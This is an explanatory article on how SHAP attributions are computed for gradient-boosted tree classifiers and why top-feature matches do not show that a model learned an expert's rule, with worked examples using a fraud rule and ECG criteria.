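# SHAP explanations of gradient-boosted classifiers, and whether matching features mean the model learned an expert's rule

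## What are a boosted-tree classifier, a hand-written heuristic and a feature attribution?

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides a machine-learning model's output among its inputs. Analysts often apply it to gradient-boosted classifiers, which sort cases into classes (fraudulent or genuine payments, say) by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. In fraud detection, according to *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026), the version of SHAP made for trees has become close to a default way of explaining such models to regulators. Researchers who publish such a classifier often note that the inputs SHAP ranks highest are ones that experts in the field already rely on. Some conclude from this that the model works by the experts' own logic. Judging that conclusion requires knowing what the model computes, what an expert's rule consists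 of, and what a SHAP value measures.

### Boosted trees

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a case. Each question compares one feature (an input variable, such as the amount of a payment) with a threshold, and the answer determines which question comes next. The series ends at a leaf, which holds a decision in an ordinary decision tree but a numerical score in the trees that boosting uses. *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the tutorial for the widely used implementation XGBoost, illustrates this with a tree that sorts family members by whether they would like a computer game, then adds a second tree whose scores complement those of the first.

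A single tree is usually too weak to be useful, so boosting builds many in sequence. It fits a tree, leaves it fixed, and fits the next one to the remaining error. Each case lands on one leaf per tree, and the model's output is the sum of those leaves' scores. In *XGBoost*, the paper that introduced the software, Chen and Guestrin (2016) add a penalty on the number of leaves and on large scores. They also use shrinkage, which multiplies each new tree's scores by a small factor so that later trees have some error left to correct.

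In a yes-or-no problem, the sum is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts a sum s into a probability p. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 0.5, and negative log-odds mean a lower probability. The sum starts from a base score. XGBoost's *Intercept* explains that the user sees this score as a probability and the software converts it into log-odds before adding the trees.

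For example, a fraud model with only two trees might have a base score of −2 in log-odds, a probability of about 0.12. If a payment lands on a leaf with a value of 1.2 in the first tree and 0.5 in the second, the total is −2 + 1.2 + 0.5 = −0.3. The logistic function converts this to a probability of about 0.43 that the payment is fraudulent.

The trees' contributions add up in log-odds but not in probability. Here the second tree's 0.5 raises the probability from 0.31 to 0.43. Added before the 1.2, it would have raised the probability only from 0.12 to 0.18. This is a good reason to explain a boosted classifier on the log-odds scale, where a leaf's contribution is the same size in any order.

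Each leaf's score is −G/(H + λ), where G is the sum of the errors for the training cases on that leaf, H is the sum of their weights, and λ is the penalty on large scores. A case's error is its current predicted probability p minus its true label (1 for fraud and 0 otherwise), and its weight is p(1 − p). If 20 training payments fall on a leaf of the first tree and 6 of them are frauds, the starting probability of 0.12 predicts about 2.4 frauds, so G is 2.4 − 6, or −3.6. H is about 2.1. With λ set to 1 and no shrinkage, the leaf's score is 3.6/3.1, or about 1.2, as in the example.

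The algorithm also chooses the questions mechanically. In its basic form, it tries every possible threshold on every feature, keeps the split that most reduces the penalised error, and repeats the search inside each branch. XGBoost's tutorial warns that considering one feature at a time can produce a useless model in some edge cases. A tree two questions deep can still represent a condition on two features jointly, because the second question applies only to cases with a particular answer to the first. But the algorithm chooses thresholds and combinations to reduce error on the training data, so an expert's rule can influence them only through that data.

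Real models are too large to read leaf by leaf. Zhou, Luo and Du (2026), in *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, trained XGBoost to recognise a thickened heart muscle from electrocardiogram (ECG) measurements. Their model had 300 trees, each up to six questions deep. A tree of that depth has up to 64 leaves, so the model could contain up to 19,200 scores.

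### Hand-written heuristics

A hand-written heuristic is a one-line decision rule that a person has written, usually from experience. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes card-payment systems in which investigators write these rules as if-then statements. One example refuses an internet payment on an unsecured website. Another gives a payment a fraud score of 0.95 if the previous transaction took place on a different continent less than an hour before.

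The second rule comes apart into three components:

- **Features:** the location of the previous transaction and the time since it.
- **Thresholds:** one hour. (The location needs no threshold, since the continent is either different or not.)
- **Logic:** "and", which joins the two conditions, together with the score that follows when both hold. Investigators choose these scores arbitrarily, by the Handbook's own account.

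A heuristic can also connect its rules with "or". In the Handbook's system, a payment fails if it triggers any one of the blocking rules, though a single rule may require several conditions to hold together. Other heuristics award points for each condition and compare the total with a cut-off. A complete heuristic must also specify what to do when, for example, two rules give opposite verdicts or a value is missing.

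Some medical rules add measurements together and compare the total with a threshold. The Sokolow–Lyon criterion for a thickened heart muscle, as Zhou and colleagues quote it, adds the depth of the S wave in lead V1 to the height of the R wave in lead V5 or V6, and is positive if the sum is above 3.5 millivolts. The leads are different electrical views of the heart. The R wave is the main upward stroke of a heartbeat on the trace, and the S wave is the downward stroke after it. A very tall R wave can make up for a shallow S wave, which would not be possible under a rule that required each voltage to pass its own threshold. The Cornell criterion, another test for the same condition, adds two other voltages and sets the threshold at 2.8 millivolts for men and 2.0 for women, so the patient's sex matters only because it changes the threshold.

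The running example is an invented rule that flags a payment if the amount is large (A) and the account is new (B). "Large" means more than $1,000, and "new" means opened within the last 30 days. Changing the second limit to 60 days keeps the same features and logic but produces a different rule, which flags a different set of customers. Replacing "and" with "or" also produces a different rule. A $5,000 payment from a ten-year-old account would then be flagged, although the original rule lets it through.

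### Feature attributions

Nobody can directly compare a one-line rule with thousands of leaf scores, so the comparison uses a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its part in the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, note that an attribution can cover a single prediction or a whole dataset. The usual dataset-level measure at the time was gain, the total reduction in error from all the splits on a feature. Lundberg and Lee showed that gain can fall when a feature's effect on the model grows. In their example, two small trees predict from fever and cough. The first gives a high output only if both are present, and the second does the same but also adds to the output whenever there is a cough. Gain is lower for cough in the second tree, even though cough matters more there.

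They proposed SHAP values as the remedy. These adapt the Shapley value, a game theory formula for sharing a team's earnings among its members. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) describes SHAP as sharing out the difference between the prediction for one case and the average prediction. Suppose the two-tree model above has an average output of −1.8 in log-odds. (This average is generally not the base score, because the trees have added something to nearly every case.) The payment's output was −0.3, so the difference to explain is 1.5. SHAP might credit 0.9 of it to the amount, 0.7 to the age of the account and −0.1 to the country. A positive value pushes the prediction towards "fraud" and a negative one pushes it away.

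To summarize the whole model, analysts usually average the sizes of each feature's SHAP values over many cases, ignoring the signs, and list the features in descending order. This is the mean absolute SHAP ranking, and it is what people mean by a model's "top features". It doesn't show which values of a feature raise or lower the prediction. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, a tutorial, trains XGBoost to predict which customers of a Portuguese bank will take up a savings product, and the means of contact ranks first. The ranking doesn't show whether mobile or landline calls worked better, but a separate plot of SHAP values against the categories shows that mobile calls did.

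People compare such a list with what experts already do for several reasons. The most common is trust. Zhou and colleagues write that a global ranking lets clinicians check a model's logic against what they know. Financial regulators want explanations for related reasons, and the Bank for International Settlements' *Managing explanations* (2025) lists transparency, accountability, compliance and consumer trust. Another reason is debugging. The data scientists interviewed for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) hoped that explanations would help them find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. Expert knowledge can help with this, as it did in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a study of ground that slides sideways in earthquakes. SHAP values revealed a pattern that contradicted the expectation that stronger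 shaking makes sliding more likely. After the researchers corrected the model, the contribution of shaking rose with its strength.

A match may also help to justify retiring the rule. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) recounts how banks have moved from hand-crafted rule engines towards models trained on data. A manager approving that change will want some assurance that the old knowledge has not been lost. Accuracy is a separate part of the case. In *Given, When, Then, Again*, Mughal, Fatima and Bilal (2026) compared XGBoost with a tuned threshold rule at identifying repeated steps in software tests that were worth merging. XGBoost scored 0.891 and the rule 0.836 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

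Finally, the comparison can reveal something new. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) examines a 301-rule model that predicts arm swelling after radiotherapy. Body mass index ranked as the model's most relevant factor, which agreed with clinical knowledge. A prominent factor that did not agree with clinical knowledge might have been an error or a discovery.

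The same result does not suit all these purposes. A model that reproduced the old rule exactly would be reassuring, but there would be no point in installing it. The improvement Mughal and colleagues measured must come from cases where the classifier and the rule disagree. The Fraud Detection Handbook expects a trained model to find frauds through patterns beyond the investigators' experience. So "the model has learned the rule" is best taken to mean that the model contains the rule, perhaps with additions, and the claim needs to be stated more exactly than it usually is.

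### Feature match and rule recovery

A **feature match** is the finding that a model's top SHAP features are the ones the heuristic uses. For the payment rule, these are amount and account age. **Rule recovery** is the stronger claim that the model also combines those features with the heuristic's thresholds and logic. For the payment rule, the model's fraud score would have to jump when the amount passes about $1,000 and the account is less than about 30 days old, and stay low when only one of these conditions holds. Recovery can be partial, for example when the logic is right but a threshold is misplaced. A feature match does not show whether the model uses the heuristic's thresholds or logic, since a model that flags payments on either condition alone would also have amount and account age as its top features.

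Studies usually report the weaker finding, a feature match. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care. Of these, 64 used an explanation method, most often SHAP, and usually to rank features over the whole dataset. Few tied the explanation to a risk threshold or a treatment decision. A ranking contains no thresholds or logic, so by itself it can establish at most that the features match.

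Papers often compare a model's top features with known risk factors or general clinical understanding, rather than with an expert's rule. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), the top features of an XGBoost model of deaths in intensive care are age, lowest blood oxygen, blood urea nitrogen, lactate and breathing rate, and the paper reports that these match well-established correlates of mortality. *Explainable machine learning for stroke risk prediction* ranks features by mean absolute SHAP value to examine whether the important ones are consistent with clinical understanding.

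Zhou and colleagues do name a rule, and their wording moves from claiming that the features match to claiming that the model learned the rule. With one of their three sets of ECG measurements, the heights of the R waves in V5 and V1 ranked second and third. They write that this "directly validates" the Sokolow–Lyon criterion, and later that a model with such top features is "applying logic that cardiologists can immediately recognize". The second phrase claims rule recovery, but they report no test of whether the model adds two voltages together or changes its classification near 3.5 millivolts. The feature match is also only partial, because the criterion uses the S wave in V1 and the model's feature is the R wave in that lead. They extend the validation to the Cornell criterion, which uses neither feature because it takes its voltages from leads aVL and V3.

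## How is a SHAP value computed for boosted trees?

A SHAP ranking combines values computed separately for each prediction. Each value measures how much the model's output changes, on average, when one feature of the case becomes known. For a rule with two conditions, the values are simple enough to calculate by hand.

### The Shapley formula

The formula, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1951, requires knowing what every possible subgroup of a team would earn without the other members. In machine learning, the members are the features and the earnings are the model's output for one case. A **value function**, v(S), gives the output when only the features in the set S are known. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses the expected output given the known features, averaged over the values that the unknown features might take.

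The SHAP value of feature i, written φᵢ, is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features, |S| is the number in the set S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out i, including the empty set. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features in S. The first bracket is a weight. If the features become known one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly those in S come before i. There are M! orders in all, with |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. The SHAP value is therefore the average change that feature i makes over all possible orders.

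In the running example, suppose the model is the payment rule itself, which outputs 1 for a flagged payment and 0 for any other. Suppose also that half of all payments are large (A), half come from new accounts (B), and the two conditions are independent. For a payment that meets both, the expected output before either condition is known is 1/4, the share of payments that the rule flags. If only A is known, the expected output rises to 1/2, because half of large payments come from new accounts. It is also 1/2 if only B is known, and it is 1 if both are known. A therefore adds 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 if it comes first and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 if it comes second, so its average is 3/8. B's average is also 3/8. The two averages add up to 3/4, the difference between the output of 1 and the baseline of 1/4.

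The same calculation gives the values for the other kinds of payment:

| Payment | Output | SHAP value of amount | SHAP value of account age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, new account | 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Large, old account | 0 | 1/8 | −3/8 |
| Small, new account | 0 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| Small, old account | 0 | −1/8 | −1/8 |

A large payment from an old account gets a positive SHAP value for its amount, even though the rule allows the payment. In half of the feature orderings, the amount comes first, and adding it raises the expected output.

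Four properties together determine the formula. Efficiency means the SHAP values add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. Symmetry gives equal credit to features that make the same difference to every set, as A and B do for a payment that meets both conditions. The dummy property gives zero to a feature that never changes the value function. Here, the customer's country would be such a feature if it were independent of amount and account age. Additivity means if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its SHAP values are the sums of their SHAP values.

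Only one division has all four properties. For the payment that meets both conditions, knowing A adds 1/4 to the baseline and knowing B adds 1/4, which would bring the output to 3/4. The actual output is 1, so knowing both adds a joint bonus of 1/4. Efficiency and the dummy property assign each separate bonus to its own feature, and symmetry divides the joint bonus equally. By additivity, A's total is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Any value function, with any number of features, can be broken into bonuses of this kind, so the four properties always determine a single division.

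### What was wrong with split-based importance

Lundberg and Lee's fever-and-cough example shows why gain can fall when a feature's effect rises. A quarter of the patients fall on each of four leaves. The first tree outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The second outputs 90 for both symptoms, 10 for a cough alone and 0 otherwise.

The first tree splits on fever, which reduces the mean squared error from 1,200 to 800, and then on cough, which removes the remaining 800. The second tree splits on cough first, which reduces the error from 1,425 to 800. Cough's gain is therefore lower in the second tree (625) than in the first (800), mainly because its split is at the top of the tree.

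An older method for explaining single predictions, named after Ando Saabas, has the same fault. It follows the patient down the tree and credits each change in the expected output to the feature at that split. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is the SHAP calculation with only one order of features, their order on the path.

| Measure of cough's importance | First tree | Second tree |
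|---|---|---|
| Gain | 800 | 625 |
| Saabas value, patient with both symptoms | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP value, same patient | 30 | 35 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, all patients | 20 | 25 |

SHAP values rise with cough's effect because they have a property called consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, the feature's SHAP value cannot fall. This matters for comparisons with an expert's rule because gain can differ between conditions that the rule treats alike. For example, a tree that reproduced the payment rule with amount at the top would give account age twice the gain of amount.

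Lundberg and colleagues also checked whether the SHAP division matches people's intuition. They showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online, told them that having both symptoms had raised a person's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between fever and cough. The most common answer was 30 each, the same as the SHAP division. This is mild support, since people who agree about a tree with two questions may still be unable to interpret a model with hundreds of trees.

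### How TreeSHAP avoids the sum over subsets

The Shapley formula for one feature has a term for every subset of the other features, so each added feature roughly doubles the computation. Thirty features have about a billion subsets.

Lundberg and colleagues begin with a slow method that evaluates the subsets one by one. For each subset, it starts at the top of the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that the case takes. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights the results by the shares of training cases that went each way. The resulting weighted average is the path-dependent value function. Suppose the payment rule is a tree with amount at the top, and half of the training payments were large. If we know only that the account is new, half the weight goes to the "small" leaf, which scores 0. The other half goes through the account-age split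 to the leaf that scores 1. The value is 1/2, as before. With T trees, L leaves per tree and M features, the method needs on the order of T × L × 2^M steps.

TreeSHAP sends all the feature subsets down the tree together. At a split on amount, subsets that include amount follow the payment's own branch, while the rest are divided between the two branches in proportion to the number of training cases that took each. A subset's weight in the Shapley formula depends on its size, so the algorithm keeps a separate total for each size. It updates these totals when it reaches a new feature, and if the same feature appears again on the path, it first undoes the earlier update.

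At each leaf, the algorithm removes the path's features one at a time and adds w × (o − z) × (leaf score) to each feature's SHAP value. o is 1 if the case passes every split on that feature along the path and 0 otherwise, z is the share of weight that would get through those splits if the feature were unknown, and w is the total weight that reaches the leaf, summed over subsets of the path's other features. In the payment tree, only one leaf has a nonzero score, which is 1. For amount, o is 1 and z is 1/2. The subset without account age has a weight of 1/2, and half of that reaches the leaf, which gives 1/4. The subset with account age also has a weight of 1/2, and all of it reaches the leaf, so w is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The contribution is 3/4 × 1/2 × 1 = 3/8, the same answer as before.

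Most of the speedup comes from ignoring features off the path, since they cannot affect whether a case reaches the leaf. If the tree's depth is D, at most D features remain. These have up to 2^D subsets but only D + 1 subset sizes. Removing one feature takes about D steps and there are up to D features, so each leaf takes about D² steps and the whole model takes about T × L × D². For a model the size of the heart-muscle classifier described earlier, with 300 trees of depth 6, that is roughly 700,000 steps per patient. With 30 features, the slow method would need about 20 trillion. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

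The algorithm can treat each tree separately because SHAP values add across trees. If the model is f = f₁ + f₂, the expected output of f for any set of known features is the sum of the expected outputs of f₁ and f₂. The differences in the Shapley formula, and their weighted sum, therefore split into one part per tree. If the feature "amount" has a SHAP value of 0.6 in one tree and 0.3 in another, its value in the two-tree model is 0.9. The base score is the same for every case, so it shifts the baseline but does not change the SHAP values.

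This only works in log-odds, where the trees' scores add up. According to the SHAP documentation, the package's tree explainer uses that scale by default for XGBoost classifiers. It can explain probabilities directly, but only with the interventional value function.

### What "exact" means

The alternative to TreeSHAP is to sample subsets and estimate the sum, which works for any model but is slow and leaves random error. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that precise estimates for one kidney-disease dataset, with 333 features and 10,745 hospital visits, would take almost two days of processor time, or more than three years with interactions included. TreeSHAP is exact in the sense that it has no sampling error and returns what the Shapley formula gives for the chosen value function.

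The value function is a separate choice. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) write in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* that Shapley values are unique for a given game but "far from unique" for a given model. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, list three common value functions. The first replaces every unknown feature with a fixed baseline value. The path-dependent function uses the training counts in the tree's branches. The interventional function, which they call Background SHAP, fills in the unknown features from each case in a background sample and averages the model's outputs.

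Path-dependent SHAP also departs from Lundberg and colleagues' original definition, which uses the model's expected output given the known features. If new accounts rarely make large payments, knowing that an account is new should lower the estimated chance that its payment is large. But a tree that splits first on payment amount still uses the share of large payments among all training cases, because the counts at its first split don't separate new accounts from old ones. TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values from the tree's counts, but those counts only approximate the expectation in the original definition.

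Campbell and colleagues propose another value function, Eject, which follows the case down the tree, stops at the first split on an unknown feature, and uses the value assigned to that point. If those values are average outputs, then for a flagged payment in the tree with amount at the top, Eject would give 1/2 to amount and 1/4 to account age, where TreeSHAP gives 3/8 to each. Both divisions satisfy the Shapley formula and add up to 3/4. For one breast-cancer patient in their study, the feature that appeared to drive the prediction under TreeSHAP received very little credit under Eject.

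In practice, SHAP values also contain some rounding error. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) found in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that the original algorithm became numerically unstable on trees deeper than 32 levels. A faster variant, Linear TreeSHAP, can be much less accurate. In the benchmarks of *QuadraSHAP* (2026), the sum of its values differed from the required total by about 10 on trees with 10,000 leaves. Most boosted classifiers have much shallower trees, and the SHAP package checks by default that the values add up correctly.

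### WOODELF and other faster algorithms

Interventional SHAP long required more computation than the alternatives. The standard method compares every case to be explained with every case in the background sample, so three million cases and a background of five million require about 15 trillion comparisons. Nadel and Wettenstein noted in 2025 that the SHAP package limited the number of comparisons by silently using only the first 100 rows of a larger background.

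The WOODELF algorithm, published in November 2025, groups payments by which splits they pass on the path to a leaf. A path with two splits allows only four patterns. WOODELF counts the background payments with each pattern, does the Shapley arithmetic once per pattern, and looks up the result for each payment it explains. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of background payments plus the number of payments being explained, instead of the product of the two.

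The payment rule shows how this works. Take a large payment from a new account and compare it with each kind of background payment:

- **Small, old account:** the model flags the payment only if both features keep their own values, so each receives a credit of 1/2.
- **Large, old account:** only the account's age makes a difference, and it receives the full credit of 1.
- **Small, new account:** the amount receives the full credit.
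- **Large, new account:** the rule flags the background payment too, so there is no difference to credit.

If each kind makes up a quarter of the background, the amount's average credit is (1/2 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3/8.

Nadel and Wettenstein tested WOODELF with an XGBoost model of 100 trees on a network-intrusion dataset with 127 features, about three million cases to explain and five million in the background. WOODELF took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes, and they estimated that the SHAP package would have needed eight years. On a dataset of card payments, with 472,432 cases and a background of 118,108, WOODELF took 12 seconds and the best earlier method took 245 seconds. For path-dependent SHAP on the same payments, WOODELF's advantage was smaller, at 6 seconds against 16, and an existing graphics-processor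 program was faster than WOODELF. The shapiq package, which also computes SHAP values, now offers WOODELF as a faster option for large interventional calculations.

WOODELF's preparatory work grows roughly as 3^D, where D is the tree depth. That factor is about 700 at depth 6 and 14 million at depth 15. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduced the growth to about 2^D, and was 33 times as fast as the best earlier method at depth 12 and 162 times as fast at depth 15.

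Quadrature-TreeSHAP is a newer algorithm for path-dependent SHAP. It treats each of the other features as known with probability p, computes the average change that one feature makes, and averages this over all values of p from 0 to 1. For the flagged payment, the amount adds 1/4 if the account's age is unknown and 1/2 if it is known. Its average change is therefore (1 − p)/4 + p/2 = 1/4 + p/4, and averaging over p gives 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. For a tree, the average change is always a polynomial in p, and the algorithm averages it over p by evaluating it at eight fixed points. Wettenstein and colleagues found that it ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with better numerical stability. XGBoost (2026) adopted it in version 3.3.0.

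These algorithms return the same values as the older ones for the same value function, apart from rounding. They make larger background samples practical, but a feature match found with the old software would also appear with the new software.

### From single values to rankings and plots

The ranking uses mean absolute SHAP values because positive and negative values would cancel in a plain average. In the payment example, the amount's four values average zero, but their absolute values average 1/4, as do those of account age. The two features tie for first place, and any feature the rule doesn't use would score zero if it were independent of them.

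A feature's mean absolute SHAP value depends on both how often the feature affects predictions and how much. A feature that adds 2 to the log-odds of 1% of payments, and nothing to the rest, has a mean of 0.02, so it ranks below a feature that shifts the log-odds of every payment by 0.05. This complicates comparisons with expert rules because some fraud rules concern rare events, such as two payments made on different continents within an hour. A model could follow such a rule closely even if the rule's features rank low.

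A beeswarm plot, which Lundberg and colleagues call a summary plot, shows individual SHAP values. Each row is a feature, usually in order of mean absolute SHAP value, and each dot is one case. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low. Dots pile up where many cases have similar SHAP values. If red marks high feature values and blue marks low ones, a row with red dots on the right and blue dots on the left shows that high values of that feature raise the prediction. In their model of deaths over 20 years, age ranked first, and its effect changed smoothly from young to old. High blood pressure had a large effect on only a minority of people, which appeared as a long tail of dots to the right that a bar chart of averages would not have shown.

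A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the payment example, dots for amounts up to $1,000 lie at −3/8 and −1/8, and dots for larger amounts lie at 1/8 and 3/8, so the threshold appears as a step at $1,000. Lundberg and colleagues found a similar turning point in a kidney disease model, where the predicted risk began to rise at a systolic blood pressure of 125.

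The vertical spread at a single amount comes from other features. Colouring the payment dots by account age would show that the outer pair, −3/8 and 3/8, belongs to new accounts and the inner pair to old ones. For old accounts, the amount's SHAP value rises from −1/8 to 1/8 even though the rule never flags them. The SHAP value of account age falls by the same 1/4, and the output stays at 0. A step in a dependence plot therefore shows a change in the credit given to one feature, and the prediction may stay the same.

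### SHAP interaction values

An ordinary SHAP value mixes what a feature does by itself with its share of any joint effect. SHAP interaction values separate the two. For a pair of features i and j, Lundberg and colleagues define the interaction value as

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 (M − 1)!) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that contains neither feature. The second bracket compares the effect of adding i when j is known with its effect when j is unknown. If the two effects are equal for every set, the interaction value is zero. The 2 in the first bracket divides the joint effect equally between the pair, so that Φᵢⱼ = Φⱼᵢ. What remains of a feature's SHAP value after subtracting all its interaction values is its main effect.

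For a payment that meets both conditions, the second bracket is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/4. Each feature's interaction value is half of that, 1/8, and its main effect is 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4. Arranged as a grid, the results are:

| | Amount | Account age |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Account age | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Each row adds up to that feature's SHAP value, and the whole grid adds up to 3/4. Some programs may report the joint effect without halving it. Nadel and Wettenstein define the interaction value this way, which would make it 1/4 here.

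The amount's main effect is 1/4 if the payment is large and −1/4 if it is small, whatever the account's age. A dependence plot of the main effect therefore has one step and no vertical spread. The interaction value is 1/8 when the payment meets both conditions or neither, and −1/8 when it meets only one.

TreeSHAP can compute SHAP interaction values by running twice for each feature, once with that feature fixed as known and once with it fixed as unknown. This takes about M times as much computation as ordinary SHAP values, where M is the number of features. Interaction values can reveal patterns that ordinary SHAP values obscure. In the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues, being male raised the predicted risk at every age, and the beeswarm plot showed little beyond that. The interaction values between sex and age showed that the gap in risk between men and women changed with age and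 was widest at about 60.

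## Which choices change the list of top features?

The hand calculations so far assumed that new accounts are no more likely than old ones to make large payments. In real data, features are usually correlated, so two analysts can get different rankings from the same model. The ranking also depends on the comparison sample, the scale of the output and the training run.

### One rule, two trees

Suppose that 40% of payments are large and come from new accounts, 40% are small and come from old accounts, and the two mixed kinds make up 10% each. The two conditions now agree for 80% of payments. The model is still exactly the payment rule, written as a small tree that splits first on the amount and then on the account's age. Its average output is 0.4 and its output for a flagged payment is 1, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.6 between the two features.

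Under path-dependent SHAP, if only the amount is known, the payment follows the "large" branch. In that branch, 80% of the training payments came from new accounts, so the expected output is 0.8. If only the account's age is known, each top branch gets half the weight, because half of all payments are large, and the expected output is 0.5. The amount therefore adds 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 if it comes first and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it comes second, an average of 0.45. The account's age adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if second, an average of 0.15.

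A tree that splits on account age first flags the same payments, but the two SHAP values swap. Interventional SHAP, however, gives the same values for both trees. In the background sample, half the payments are large and half come from new accounts, so fixing either feature alone gives an expected output of 0.5. Each feature contributes 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, which averages 0.30.

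| | Path-dependent, amount at the top | Path-dependent, account age at the top | Interventional, either tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, flagged payment | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Account age, flagged payment | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Amount, mean absolute SHAP | 0.325 | 0.205 | 0.25 |
| Account age, mean absolute SHAP | 0.205 | 0.325 | 0.25 |

The last two rows average over all payments, so the order of the questions determines which feature tops the list. That order may be accidental, because both questions reduce the error equally at the top of the tree, and the order of the columns or a few extra training cases can determine which one the algorithm picks.

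*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that this can happen with two trees that score almost the same on the usual measures of split quality. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), the same feature even gets a positive value in one tree and a negative value in an equivalent tree. The effect is probably smaller in a boosted model with hundreds of trees, where different features can be at the root of different trees. Campbell and colleagues found that path-dependent and interventional values were nearly identical in their experiments, at least relative to how much either differed from the values produced by their own method, Eject.

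### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP's original value function is the expected output given the known features, and researchers call it conditional or observational. In the example above, it would be 0.8 whichever feature is known, and each feature would again get 0.30. But conditional SHAP can differ sharply from interventional SHAP, and researchers have argued since 2019 about which is right.

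*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues against conditional SHAP using a simple case, in which the model never uses a copied feature. Suppose a model flags large payments using only the dollar amount, and half of all payments are large. The dataset also has a column with the same amounts in euros. For a large payment, the euro amount determines the dollar amount, so adding it first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, while adding it second changes nothing. Its conditional SHAP value is the average of these effects, 0.25, the same as for the dollar amount. Interventional SHAP gives 0.5 to the dollar amount and 0 to the copy. Path-dependent SHAP gives the same values, since no tree splits on the euro column.

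Janzing and colleagues argue that a model's inputs cause its output in a plain sense, because anyone can enter different numbers and see what comes out. In their view, measuring an input's effect means setting it to a value and leaving the other inputs as they usually are, even if the real quantities always move together. Interventional SHAP does this. The SHAP software had used this calculation as a convenient approximation to the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional calculation is the correct one, so approximating the conditional one more closely would make SHAP worse.

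Another objection is that conditional values are hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that if every value in a dataset is unique, any one feature is enough to identify a case. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, regardless of what the model does. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. It used only three of the ten features, but the other seven still received credit under the conditional values. Pooling patients with similar values reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how much the analyst pools.

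The main argument against interventional SHAP is that it combines feature values that never occur together. For example, it might evaluate the model on an account opened yesterday with 500 past payments. The training data doesn't constrain the model's output for such an account, yet that output affects the SHAP values. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated features, where many of the combinations being averaged lie well outside the training data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the statisticians Aas, Jullum and Løland rejected interventional values for risk management on these grounds, since such values can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features.

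Crediting an unused feature can also be useful, for example when a lender has removed a sensitive characteristic from a model and wants to know whether other features still carry the same information. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, in which neighbourhood stands in for race, as the classic case, but concludes that both value functions have serious problems.

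Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional value for body mass index was zero, but the conditional value was not, because body mass index is correlated with the features the model uses.

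They then ran an experiment for each side. The first used a logistic regression model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking than the conditional one, because the conditional ranking included some features that had little or no effect on the model's output. The interventional ranking therefore suits an applicant who wants to know what to change.

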